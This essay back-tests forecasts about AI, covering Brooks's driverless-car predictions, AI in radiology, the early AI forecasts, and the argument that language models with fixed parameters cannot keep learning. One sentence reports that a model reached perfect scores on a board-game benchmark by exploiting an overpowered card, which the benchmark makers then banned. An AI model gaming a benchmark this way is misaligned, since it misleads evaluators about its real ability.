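Brooks (2015) had described the mistake in both arguments before Hinton spoke. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, he argues that people see a machine perform well and credit it with all the abilities a person would need to perform that well. A person who can label a photograph "a baby with a stuffed toy" can also point to the baby, notice if its feet are where its eyes should be, and work out how to pick it up. An image-recognition program of 2014 could produce the label but do none of the rest.

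Driving on a clear freeway is likewise only a small part of a taxi driver's work, and detecting pneumonia on a clean X-ray is only a small part of a radiologist's. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* describes a demonstration in which an AI system correctly found a fracture in one bone of the forearm but missed another an inch away in the neighbouring bone, which nobody had trained it on.

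Brooks's distinction does not show how long AI will take to gain the missing abilities. He admitted this in the same essay, recalling that many researchers had once been sure backpropagation, the training method behind deep learning, had no future.

### Brooks's forecasts of January 2018

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a table of dated forecasts in *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018) and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most of the forecasts were that something would not happen before a given year. His main reason was that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after someone has shown that it works. For cars, he had also written in 2017 about edge cases, the rare situations that a designer hasn't planned for.

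| Forecast | Not before | What had happened by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with any pick-up and drop-off point | 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026 |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
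| Robots carry parcels from the van into the house | 2028 | No convincing demonstration |

Brooks considers his record good and, if anything, a little too optimistic. However, a forecast of this kind is wrong only if the event happens before the forecast date, so an author can make it safe by choosing an early date. The 2032 forecast was riskier because it left 14 years in which somebody could prove him wrong, and Waymo, a sister company of Google, came close after seven.

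Brooks concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service arrived eight years earlier than he predicted, but he doesn't count it as driverless. Waymo employs remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or go round a stopped lorry, and it pays gig workers about $20 to do things like shut a door that a passenger left open. The cars also choose where to stop and rarely drop him at his house.

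These are real differences from what the executives had promised. But in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) generously relaxed his definition for the 50-city forecast to count services with remote helpers, which made the forecast easier to disprove. If he relaxed it in the same way for the 2032 forecast, his only remaining defence would be the inconvenient drop-offs.

The predictions about research in his table were less reliable. He predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as fulfilling that prediction. But language models are deep neural networks, as he explains elsewhere in the same scorecard.

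### Waymo in 2026

Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reports that by November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. It also reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo's record now contradicts Brooks's January 2025 claim that the promise of safer cars was "not holding up with real data", which he based partly on the evidence of Tesla and of Cruise, a rival service that General Motors had shut down in December 2024.

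The remaining problems look much like the ones Brooks expected. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but unlike human drivers, they sometimes requested confirmation from a person first. They encountered more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

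Waymo has also had trouble on freeways, although the Munich car drove itself on one in 1987. Waymo withdrew from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. Fortune reports that in November several of its cars entered a stretch closed for construction, and that one tried to get round highway patrol cars holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides across the country.

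The scale is still small. Brooks cites an estimate that Americans drive almost 9 billion miles a day, so all the miles Waymo's cars had driven without a driver by June 2026 equal about 3% of one day's driving. The doubters were right about the date, since driverless cars were not common in 2020, and they are still right about adoption. The optimists have the better case on capability. A car can now carry passengers through a busy city with nobody at the wheel, and according to Waymo's figures it does so more safely than people do. It needs occasional help, but that matters more for the cost of the service than for whether a machine can drive.

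### Mammograms and radiologists in 2026

The best evidence on AI in radiology comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, an AI system marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

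| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that the AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. This is a much better result than the old software achieved, and it comes from ordinary screening, not a laboratory test. But at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that AI can screen patients without radiologists.

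A British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, comes closer to Hinton's forecast because it compared Google's AI with human readers. On 115,973 old mammograms, the AI detected 54.1% of cancers and the radiologists who read them first detected 43.7%. Both figures are low, probably because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared later. The AI raised slightly more false alarms. When the researchers installed it at 12 sites, the new images differed enough from the old ones that they had to reset the threshold at which it flagged a case.

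Networks now read some kinds of scan better than radiologists, as Hinton predicted. But most systems still look for one condition in one type of image, and Mousa reports that accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital that did not supply the training data.

Hinton's conclusion about jobs was badly wrong. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in radiology in 2025, and radiologists' average income, $520,000, was more than 48% higher than in 2015. An economist told Fortune that the number of active radiologists in the country had grown by about 10% in ten years. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection of 5% more jobs by 2034, against 3% for all occupations. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, points to a shortage of 600 imaging technicians around San Francisco, but this is irrelevant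 because technicians take the scans and Hinton was talking about the doctors who read them.

Premise 4 is where the argument broke down. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors, teaching and so on. Suppose AI took over all of the interpretation. Each scan would then need 64% as much of a radiologist's time, and the same staff could handle

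1 / 0.64 ≈ 1.56

times as many scans. Hospitals would need just as many radiologists as before if demand rose by 56%. That is a large increase, but it has a precedent. After hospitals replaced film with digital images, which made reading much faster, the number of scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

The calculation wouldn't hold for every radiologist. One of Mousa's readers pointed out that many now work from home and do little except read images. Rules also protect radiologists' jobs. In the United States, software that reads scans without a doctor must meet a much higher standard than software that assists one, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover it. Radiology may therefore be a poor guide to other occupations. Gans takes the survival of such an exposed profession as reassuring for other workers, but programmers, for example, have no comparable rules.

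Gans and his co-authors had examined Hinton's forecast in their book *Prediction Machines*. They listed five roles that people would keep, at least for a while, such as choosing which images to take and overruling the machine. They left open whether radiologists would fill those roles. Their doubt was more useful than a claim that machines could never read an X-ray, because they went through the job task by task.

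AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists* reports that in 2025 Hinton said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He later put his error at about a factor of three (Digital Watch, *Are we creating alien beings*), which would extend his five-year forecast to fifteen years, or 2031. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but nobody would tell medical schools to stop training radiologists because of image analysis alone, so in 2016 he must have meant more than that or not thought about the difference.

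### The forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s

Optimists were inferring general ability from narrow success long before anyone built a driverless taxi. In a 1957 talk, published with Allen Newell the next year, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. A computer beat the chess champion in 1997, about 30 years late. The theorem came 29 years late if the 1996 computer proof of the Robbins conjecture was important enough to count, and 59 years late if the prediction had to wait for the proofs of 2026.

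In a review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser (2016) looked up many such forecasts in their original context. He found that some early researchers saw chess as a short cut, because they thought whatever made people good at chess was at the core of all human intelligence. Chess programs eventually won by brute force, which gave them no other human ability.

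Simon's best-known forecast, from 1960, was that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In the same passage he explained that people would keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as work in rough surroundings or face to face with others. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI. Simon's claim about capability was still wrong by 1980, on any natural reading. But he distinguished what machines would be able to do from what employers would use them for, which Hinton failed to do in 2016.

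Marvin Minsky's forecast of 1970 is the most extreme, and its attribution is the least certain. *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article's other mistakes give some reason to believe him. It called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor as nearly ready to explore the moon. Minsky's undisputed forecasts allowed more time. In 1961 he thought machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 he wrote that most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation. Neither forecast had come true when he died in 2016.

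Other experts were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50 years. The last group was right, since no such machine existed in 2022.

Muehlhauser concludes that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people commonly exaggerate how extreme it was. After 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The next wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, which are programs that apply specialists' knowledge to one narrow job. Some of these made money. About 70% of the forecasts in the collection he studied come from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The first group's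 failed forecasts therefore can't establish that AI researchers in general promise too much.

### Dreyfus and a back-test for 1965

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the early optimism in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He observed that AI projects tended to have quick early successes and then stall. He also thought computers would struggle with ambiguous language and context, which people handle without noticing.

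Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) assessed his paper in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They considered it remarkably prescient for someone with no background in AI, and found that he was often right for the right reasons. They thought he went wrong mainly by pushing his claims too far, as when he suggested that AI might already be near its limit.

In 1965, optimists argued that AI would reach human level because it had worked so far. Their premise was fair, since within about a decade researchers had written programs that proved theorems in logic and played decent draughts. Simon allowed twenty years, which implied human-level AI by 1985, so the argument fails the back-test. The optimists wrongly assumed that methods that had worked on small problems would also work on large ones. Danny Hillis, who joined MIT's AI laboratory as a graduate student in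 the 1970s, recalled that new methods often stopped working on anything bigger or more complicated.

Without a date, the prediction that "machines will do this eventually" can survive any number of failures, whereas "machines will never do this" is wrong as soon as one machine does it. An optimist who gives no date therefore risks less than a sceptic who gives none, so not having been wrong doesn't count in the optimist's favour in a back-test.

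The fault would have been harder to see at the time. Simon's ten-year deadline did not pass until 1967, and a committee's damning report on machine translation appeared only in 1966. Muehlhauser guesses that he would have found Dreyfus persuasive in the 1960s but admits he can't be confident. Someone Dreyfus persuaded would have made better forecasts than Simon for several decades. But anyone who also accepted that the limit was near would have been wrong about chess by 1997, and about ambiguous sentences once language models could interpret them.

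## The open argument about models that stop learning after training

A language model's parameters stop changing when its training ends. The model can use what someone tells it during a conversation, but afterwards it keeps nothing unless someone saves the text and shows it again. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient can't form new memories. Researchers use the term "continual learning" for lasting learning from experience after a system has gone into use. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning from reward, considers the phrase redundant, saying in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that "all learning is continual."

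Some researchers expect language models to stall short of human-level ability because the models stop learning after training. People become experts by learning from years of their own work, and a model with fixed parameters seems unable to do the same. Nobody knows yet whether this argument is right, but a back-test can show how accurate its predictions would have been if someone had made it in 2020.

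### Byrnes's linear algebra test

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also studies how the brain learns, makes a detailed version of this argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* and the discussion below it. He argues that a model trained to imitate people could not also pick up their ability to learn, because it would have to reproduce, with fixed parameters, what a real learning algorithm achieves by changing its parameters over millions of steps.

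Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment. Developers train a model on text with everything that depends on linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) removed. They then put linear algebra textbooks into its context, the text it can take into account at once. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the textbooks, no matter how much working it wrote out. His reasoning has four steps.

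1. A model produces each piece of text in one pass through its layers, with the same parameters every time.
2. Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so the number of layers limits how many new ideas can build on one another.
3. Linear algebra needs more steps than that, since eigenvectors make no sense to someone who doesn't understand matrix multiplication, and so on down.
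4. The model's own notes don't help, because they are only more text that it has to make sense of in a single pass.

A person with the same textbooks would need weeks or months, but her brain would change as she read, so she would later understand sentences that made no sense to her at first.

A commenter disputed the fourth step, arguing that a chain of thought has no fixed limit on its number of steps because whatever a model writes goes back in at the first layer. The commenter added that training by reward could teach a model to write explanations that suit its own lower layers, and to try another when one doesn't help. The commenter conceded that current models are bad at this. Byrnes replied that a textbook is already an explanation of that kind.

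The fourth step would have seemed just as plausible in 2020, and a broad reading of it would have ruled out something models have since done. They have solved problems by writing tens of thousands of tokens of working while their parameters stayed fixed. Byrnes can fairly answer that those models already had the necessary concepts from training, but this limits the argument to concepts that are new to the model. He acknowledges that nobody has run the linear algebra experiment.

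His forecast covers much more than mathematics. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that language models will not reach superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", whatever developers add to them. His example is founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. He argues that some algorithm can do this because groups of people have done it, and he expects researchers to find one in "probably 5–25 years". He also says he could be wrong about language models.

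### LeCun's dead end

LeCun's claim is broader and does not depend on fixed parameters. He left Meta in November 2025, and in January he told the New York Times that the industry would eventually reach a dead end after spending hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026). NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026) adds that he wants designs that better understand the physical world. He was more specific in a Financial Times interview that month, calling language models a dead end for superintelligence, according to Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry* (2026).

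"Eventually" sets no deadline, but at Davos in January 2025 he had given the current approach three to five years. After that, he thought, nobody sensible would use a language model as the central part of an AI system. This forecast is about what people will use, so it could come true because something better appeared, even if language models never stalled.

If the claim about superintelligence had been made in 2020, it would have implied only that no language model would be superintelligent by 2026. Almost everyone would have agreed with that prediction, so its success is hardly evidence for LeCun's reasons.

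### Alexander's reply

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* grants, for the sake of argument, that language models will stall and that human-level AI needs a new paradigm. Alexander denies that this makes it remote. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted T years has a T / (T + t) chance of lasting another t. It is nine years since the transformer, so the chance that no equally important advance arrives in the next three years is

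9 / (9 + 3) = 75%,

which leaves a 25% chance that one does. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the 25% point is about five years away. He doesn't expect a long wait afterwards, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went on building bigger systems, and the companies now have them.

He also argues that companies have no reason to risk a new approach while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he argues, they would spend a few confused months trying existing proposals, and progress would then continue at about the old rate.

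The Lindy estimate depends on which advance we count from. Chain of thought dates from 2024, so a step of that size should take about two more years, while a step as large as the neural network, which dates from the 1950s, should take about 70. The sceptics and their critics disagree about how large the missing step is, and the Lindy rule can't settle that. The next big advance also might not provide continual learning.

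Byrnes's essay gives a reason to doubt that a suitable proposal already exists. Researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the human cortex learns, and they still have dozens of incompatible theories. On timing, though, he is close to Alexander. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* he wrote that 10 or 20 years is more than enough time to invent and scale up techniques that don't yet exist. He disagrees with Alexander about the rate of progress. He expects the next paradigm to need a thousandth of the computing power that went into training language models in 2022, and to go from its first impressive results to superintelligence with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work. If he is right, extrapolating from language models would underestimate how fast AI will progress.

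Alexander's reply therefore answers people who take comfort from the argument. It leaves open whether language models will stall.

### The argument in 2020

In 2020, GPT-3's parameters were fixed after training, as those of later models are, and its context held only about 2,000 tokens. A sceptic could already have made the argument then, in a strong or a weak form. The main objection could also have been raised, because GPT-3 was the first demonstration that a language model could learn a task from text in its context, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

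| Version | What it implied for 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Strong | No language model will do sustained original work |
| Weak | No language model will replace a worker who learns for years on the job |

Nothing contradicted the strong version before the end of 2025. Models won gold medals at that year's Olympiad for a few hours' work on problems that already had solutions. In 2026, models with fixed parameters settled open problems that specialists had worked on for decades. These results were original by any ordinary standard, and someone who held the strong version in 2020 would hardly have expected them.

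It is less clear whether the work was sustained. A mathematician guided the months of work on the Riemann hypothesis, and he could remember in October what had failed in August. METR also had doubts in June about research projects lasting several weeks, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives an early answer of no. So the strong version fails if solving one very hard problem is enough, but survives if "sustained" means months of research without human direction. If a sceptic had chosen one of these meanings in 2020, the result would now be clear.

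The weak version of the argument passes. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, to see whether they could do its employees' jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the answer was "not yet". *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a further test, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard for an employee.

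The prediction was likely to come true even if the argument was wrong. Suppose that in 2020 the chance of no such replacement by 2026 was 99% if the argument was correct and 90% if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.1, so the outcome is only weak evidence for the argument. Epoch AI's tasks also don't isolate the cause of the models' failures, because a model whose work is below standard on its first day must have some problem other than failing to learn over the years.

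The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sees companies' slow adoption of AI as support for the weak version. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he dismisses the usual explanation, that new technology takes time to spread, and cites Byrnes's point that skilled, experienced people fit into a new economy quickly. But slow adoption can have causes unrelated to AI's abilities. Radiologists, for example, kept their jobs partly because of regulators and insurers.

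### Learning from notes

The argument also implies, more directly, that a model with fixed parameters should improve little with practice. Epoch AI built a benchmark to test this, in which models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complicated and fairly obscure board game, and can take notes between games. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported little evidence of learning. Leading models showed no improvement over 30 games and scored far below expert players.

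This was good support for the argument, but only for a few months. By October, GPT-6 Astra was getting perfect scores in more than half its attempts, though it did so by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI then banned. Ou has since found, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improve substantially over ten games.

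Notes have helped on other tests as well:

- GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, in a set-up that let it carry forward whatever notes it chose to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.
- Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, had models write short lessons from their own past attempts and merged these into guidelines. With all 191 guidelines, DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 9.5 percentage points more of its tasks.
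- ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* finds that the speed at which agents learn during long tasks has doubled about every three months from one generation of models to the next.

Ten board games involve far less experience than ten years in a job. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that, if screenshots record the work, a context of 1 million tokens covers at most half an hour at a computer and 10 billion tokens cover eight months of non-stop use. Those eight months are about 6,000 hours, or three years of 40-hour weeks. At that rate, ten years' experience would take more than 30 billion tokens. If text and audio were enough, about 40 million tokens might hold several months of work, which is only 20 times the context limit of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

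Saving the experience outside the context and looking it up when needed avoids that limit. But *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) reports that searches return more stale and low-quality entries as records build up, so a system also needs a way to forget. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) favours keeping the parameters fixed but concedes that agents "cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments".

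### Changing the parameters

The obvious alternative is to keep training the model while it is in use. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what the model already knew. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a small model 20 invented facts, one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. They then asked the model about the first 19.

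When the researchers had taught every fact by repeating the same statement, the model answered 1% of the questions correctly. When they had used 24 varied examples for each fact, it answered 46%. A copy that had not been trained on the facts, but could read the relevant one in its context, got 91%, though under more lenient marking. So for now, putting an isolated fact in a small model's context works better than training the model on it. But much of the forgotten material remained in the trained model. Even when it failed every question about a fact, it typically kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given to the statement of that fact.

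Expertise is more than a list of facts, and the comparison is closer on broader tasks. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. One method that only rewrote the model's instructions raised its score on finance questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when the model moved on to biology. Another method retrained the model while keeping it close to its earlier version, and it was the only one to finish all three subjects at or above its starting scores. However, it was poor at replacing outdated facts, and no method was best at everything.

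Newer work tries to make such updates faster or automatic. Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana released in February 2026, uses a second network to turn a document almost instantly into a small set of changes to a model's parameters. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes a November paper in which models adjust their own parameters. Downes thinks people may come to see that paper as a turning point. The researchers tested the method by damaging a model and having it repair itself, a much narrower task than learning a trade.

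### Refutation or concession

Whether these additions refute the argument depends on which of them turns out to be enough. Notes, longer contexts and retrieval don't change the model's parameters. *Prosaic Continual Learning* holds that context and memory can replace parameter updates for most practical purposes. If that is right, the argument is wrong, because its claim was that a model with fixed parameters could not build up expertise, whatever text it had. The board game results are early evidence that it can, but they don't test Byrnes's claim about new concepts, because a game uses familiar ideas such as cards and turns.

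Answering the argument by pointing to frequent retraining means accepting more of it. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Developers achieved that by releasing new models, which shows that language models as a product line keep improving. But a new version lacks what an old one learned in a particular office unless someone put that into its training.

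A system that successfully changed its own parameters at work would be fully consistent with the argument's premise. Byrnes says that such a system would learn from the program that runs the training, and not from imitating people. He would have been right about the cause, but anyone who had concluded that AI would stall would have made the same mistake as a reader who took the 10^35 estimate, a limit on one method, for a limit on the field. The standard for continual learning may also shift. When a commenter mentioned Doc-to-LoRA, Byrnes replied that it was a cool idea but not "real" continual learning.

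### Results to look for by 2027 and 2030

The following results would separate the positions if both sides accepted them now. The dates are long enough for several more generations of models.

| Version and date | Would count against it | Would count for it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, end of 2027 | A model with fixed parameters directs its own research for three months, and specialists adopt a concept it introduced | Such projects stall after days or weeks, while systems that update their parameters keep making progress |
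| Weak, end of 2030 | A model with fixed parameters improves as much as a new employee does over a year in the same job | Models match new employees in the first week but fall steadily behind over the year |

Testing the weak version of the argument requires comparing scores over time, because a single score can't show whether a model failed to learn or was never good enough. Extending the board game test from ten games to several hundred would help for the same reason. If models level off early while people keep improving, notes are a poor substitute for learning.

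A laboratory could run Byrnes's linear algebra experiment at any time, though it would have to filter a training set and train a model on what remains. Success would remove his main reason for thinking that notes can't convey new concepts. Failure would be weaker evidence in his favour unless the model was otherwise strong at mathematics. His billion-dollar company test is harder, but its result would be plainer. Only a success would be conclusive, since a model could fail at business for many reasons.

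## What the cases share and why it is hard to say who was wrong

Some of the forecasters in the seven cases were wrong about what AI could do. Others were wrong about the timing, relied on a faulty mechanism, or made a claim that no result could contradict.

| Case | Kind of argument | Premise that failed | What the forecaster got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry | In-principle: machines feel nothing | Readers will notice the lack of feeling | The capability, if fooling ordinary readers is enough; nothing checkable, if the poem must come from feeling |
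| Competition mathematics | Extrapolation from small models | The method will stay the same | The date |
| Research mathematics | In-principle: machines can't originate anything | Recombining known ideas can't solve an open problem | The capability |
| Common sense and meaning | Lists of failures, and a definition of meaning | A model can't learn to add from text alone | The capability, for sums and most of the test questions; nothing checkable, for meaning |
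| Long answers | In-principle: small errors multiply | Models can't correct enough of their errors | The mechanism |
| Driverless cars and radiology | Optimistic: from a demonstration to a whole job | Doing part of a job well is close to doing all of it | The date for cars; the effect on jobs for radiology |
| Learning after training | In-principle: the parameters are fixed | None clearly, so far | Not yet known |

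Several of these verdicts depend on how we read the claim. The estimate of 10^35 parameters, for example, failed only if we read it as a forecast for AI in general.

### Assumptions that recur

The most common hidden premise is that the method will stay the same. The 10^35 estimate and LeCun's formula both need it to set a limit on AI. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, gives an older example. The first computers ran on vacuum tubes, and physics rules out fitting a million of those into a square inch. Engineers avoided this limit by inventing transistors. A prediction that computers would always be huge would therefore have failed, even though its claim about vacuum tubes was correct.

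The same thing can happen with resources. In a comment on Aaronson's *On being wrong about AI*, Ernest Davis recalled that in about 1988 he was perfectly confident that nothing like YouTube would ever exist. He hadn't realised how much bandwidth could grow.

Sceptics also often assume that today's failures are permanent. Carlini, a computer security researcher, distinguishes between what models "can not" do and what they "currently do not" do, and a list of wrong answers is evidence only of what they currently do not do. Optimists make the opposite mistake when they assume that today's rate of progress is permanent. Carlini's example is NASA, which received 0.1% of the American federal budget in 1958. That share grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, and by 1969 people had landed on the moon. Someone extrapolating from the 1960s might have expected a moon base and a landing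 on Mars, but NASA's share soon fell by half and never recovered.

A third assumption is that a task requires whatever faculty people use for it. People write poems out of feeling, solve open problems by insight and learn to add by counting things, so it seemed that a machine would need feeling, insight or a connection to the world. The assumption has also misled optimists, such as the early researchers who saw chess as a shortcut to general intelligence. Carlini remarks that nobody asks whether Stockfish, the strongest chess program, understands chess.

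These assumptions are often reasonable. Methods usually change little within a year or two, and many of today's failures will still be there next year. The cases can't show how often such assumptions lead to wrong conclusions, because they include few of the arguments that have relied on them.

### Vague claims

News reports disagree about who solved the Riemann hypothesis. The Euronews headline *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credits AI, while the headline of Williams's article credits "an Anthropic mathematician". Both are defensible, since Alpöge guided Claude for months and Claude did much of the work. But a forecast that AI would not prove the hypothesis by 2026 would be wrong under the first headline and arguably right under the second.

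Forecasters who grade themselves have the same difficulty. In a review published with 25 predictions for 2025, Marcus judged his predictions about the technical and economic limits of generative AI to be largely on target. He admitted he was "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round and it then raised money at a valuation of more than $150 billion. The funding forecast is easy to grade, but it is harder to grade his prediction that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, would keep having trouble with physics. He could be right for decades if one impossible movement in a thousand videos counts as trouble, or wrong after one good release if he meant that viewers would often notice errors.

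### Tests that people redefine

People often stop treating a test as important once a machine passes it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that chess was a symbol of thinking until Deep Blue beat Kasparov, after which it mattered much less. When GPT-4.5 passed a version of Turing's test in 2025, it got very little news coverage. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people reclassify such abilities as merely mechanical to keep humanity distinct.

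People who give a test less weight after a machine passes it may sometimes be making excuses, but they can also have a good reason. A test is usually a proxy for something broader. We can assume that a person who wins a medal at the Mathematical Olympiad can also tell the time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that a Gemini model achieved a gold-medal score, but that the best model in a test on analogue clocks read them correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Olympiad problems are therefore a poorer guide to a machine's other abilities than to a person's, which is a reason to give them less weight when judging machines.

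One way to tell a correction from an excuse is to ask whether the objection to the test was available before a machine passed it. Crude programs were fooling readers of poetry long before language models existed, so it was fair to say in 2024 that fooling readers proves little. An objection that nobody raised until the result was known deserves more suspicion, though it may still be correct.

Sometimes a definition matters to a contract. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend partly on when OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI's charter defines as systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". Under an October 2025 agreement, an independent panel of experts must verify any announcement that OpenAI has reached it. The panel will have to decide what "most" means and what counts as outperforming people.

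Another difficulty is that developers may have trained their models on old test questions. To guard against memorisation, the makers of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, keep adding new problems. But according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a model that gets 33% on one set may do worse on the next. Scores from different years are therefore harder to compare.

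### Famous quotations and hindsight

The best-known failed forecasts are poor evidence of how often forecasters fail, because people repeat them for being wrong. Suppose that one sceptical forecast in five fails, and that writers quote each failure ten times as often as each success. Then

(0.2 × 10) / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8) ≈ 71%

of the forecasts a reader comes across will have failed. Popular quotations also tend to lose their context. Carlini, for example, quotes the 1970 forecast that Minsky denied making.

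One remedy is to choose the forecasters without looking at their results. Dan Luu, a programmer, did this when he reviewed the predictions of futurists from a Wikipedia list. He found that their predictions and their reasoning were generally wrong. The futurist Ray Kurzweil is often said to have been right 86% of the time, but Luu checked the same predictions and got 7%. Peter Norvig, a prominent AI researcher, commented on Aaronson's post that Kurzweil's methods seem weak to him, but that he increasingly trusts Kurzweil's predictions because they have proved better than his own. Luu and Norvig may have had different predictions in mind, or may have scored them differently.

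Forecasters can also publish predictions that others can check. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The forecasters chose the questions and graded the answers themselves, but they published their misses.

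Hindsight bias affects how people judge all these records. In experiments the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about an obscure historical conflict. Those who were told how it ended rated that ending as more likely than those who weren't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Carlini expects the same to happen with language models. Whether progress continues or stops, he expects people to think the outcome was obvious, either because the trend had been steady or because no exponential lasts forever.

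### Surveys with fixed wording

Surveys of AI researchers avoid some of these problems, because the questions stay the same and the researchers answer before the outcome is known. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers on when AI would reach 32 milestones, most of them quite specific. The laundry milestone, for example, required a machine to fold "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023.

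In 2023, Alexander graded the first two surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The table shows some of his results. Each forecast is the year by which the researchers gave a 50% chance of success.

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | First met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
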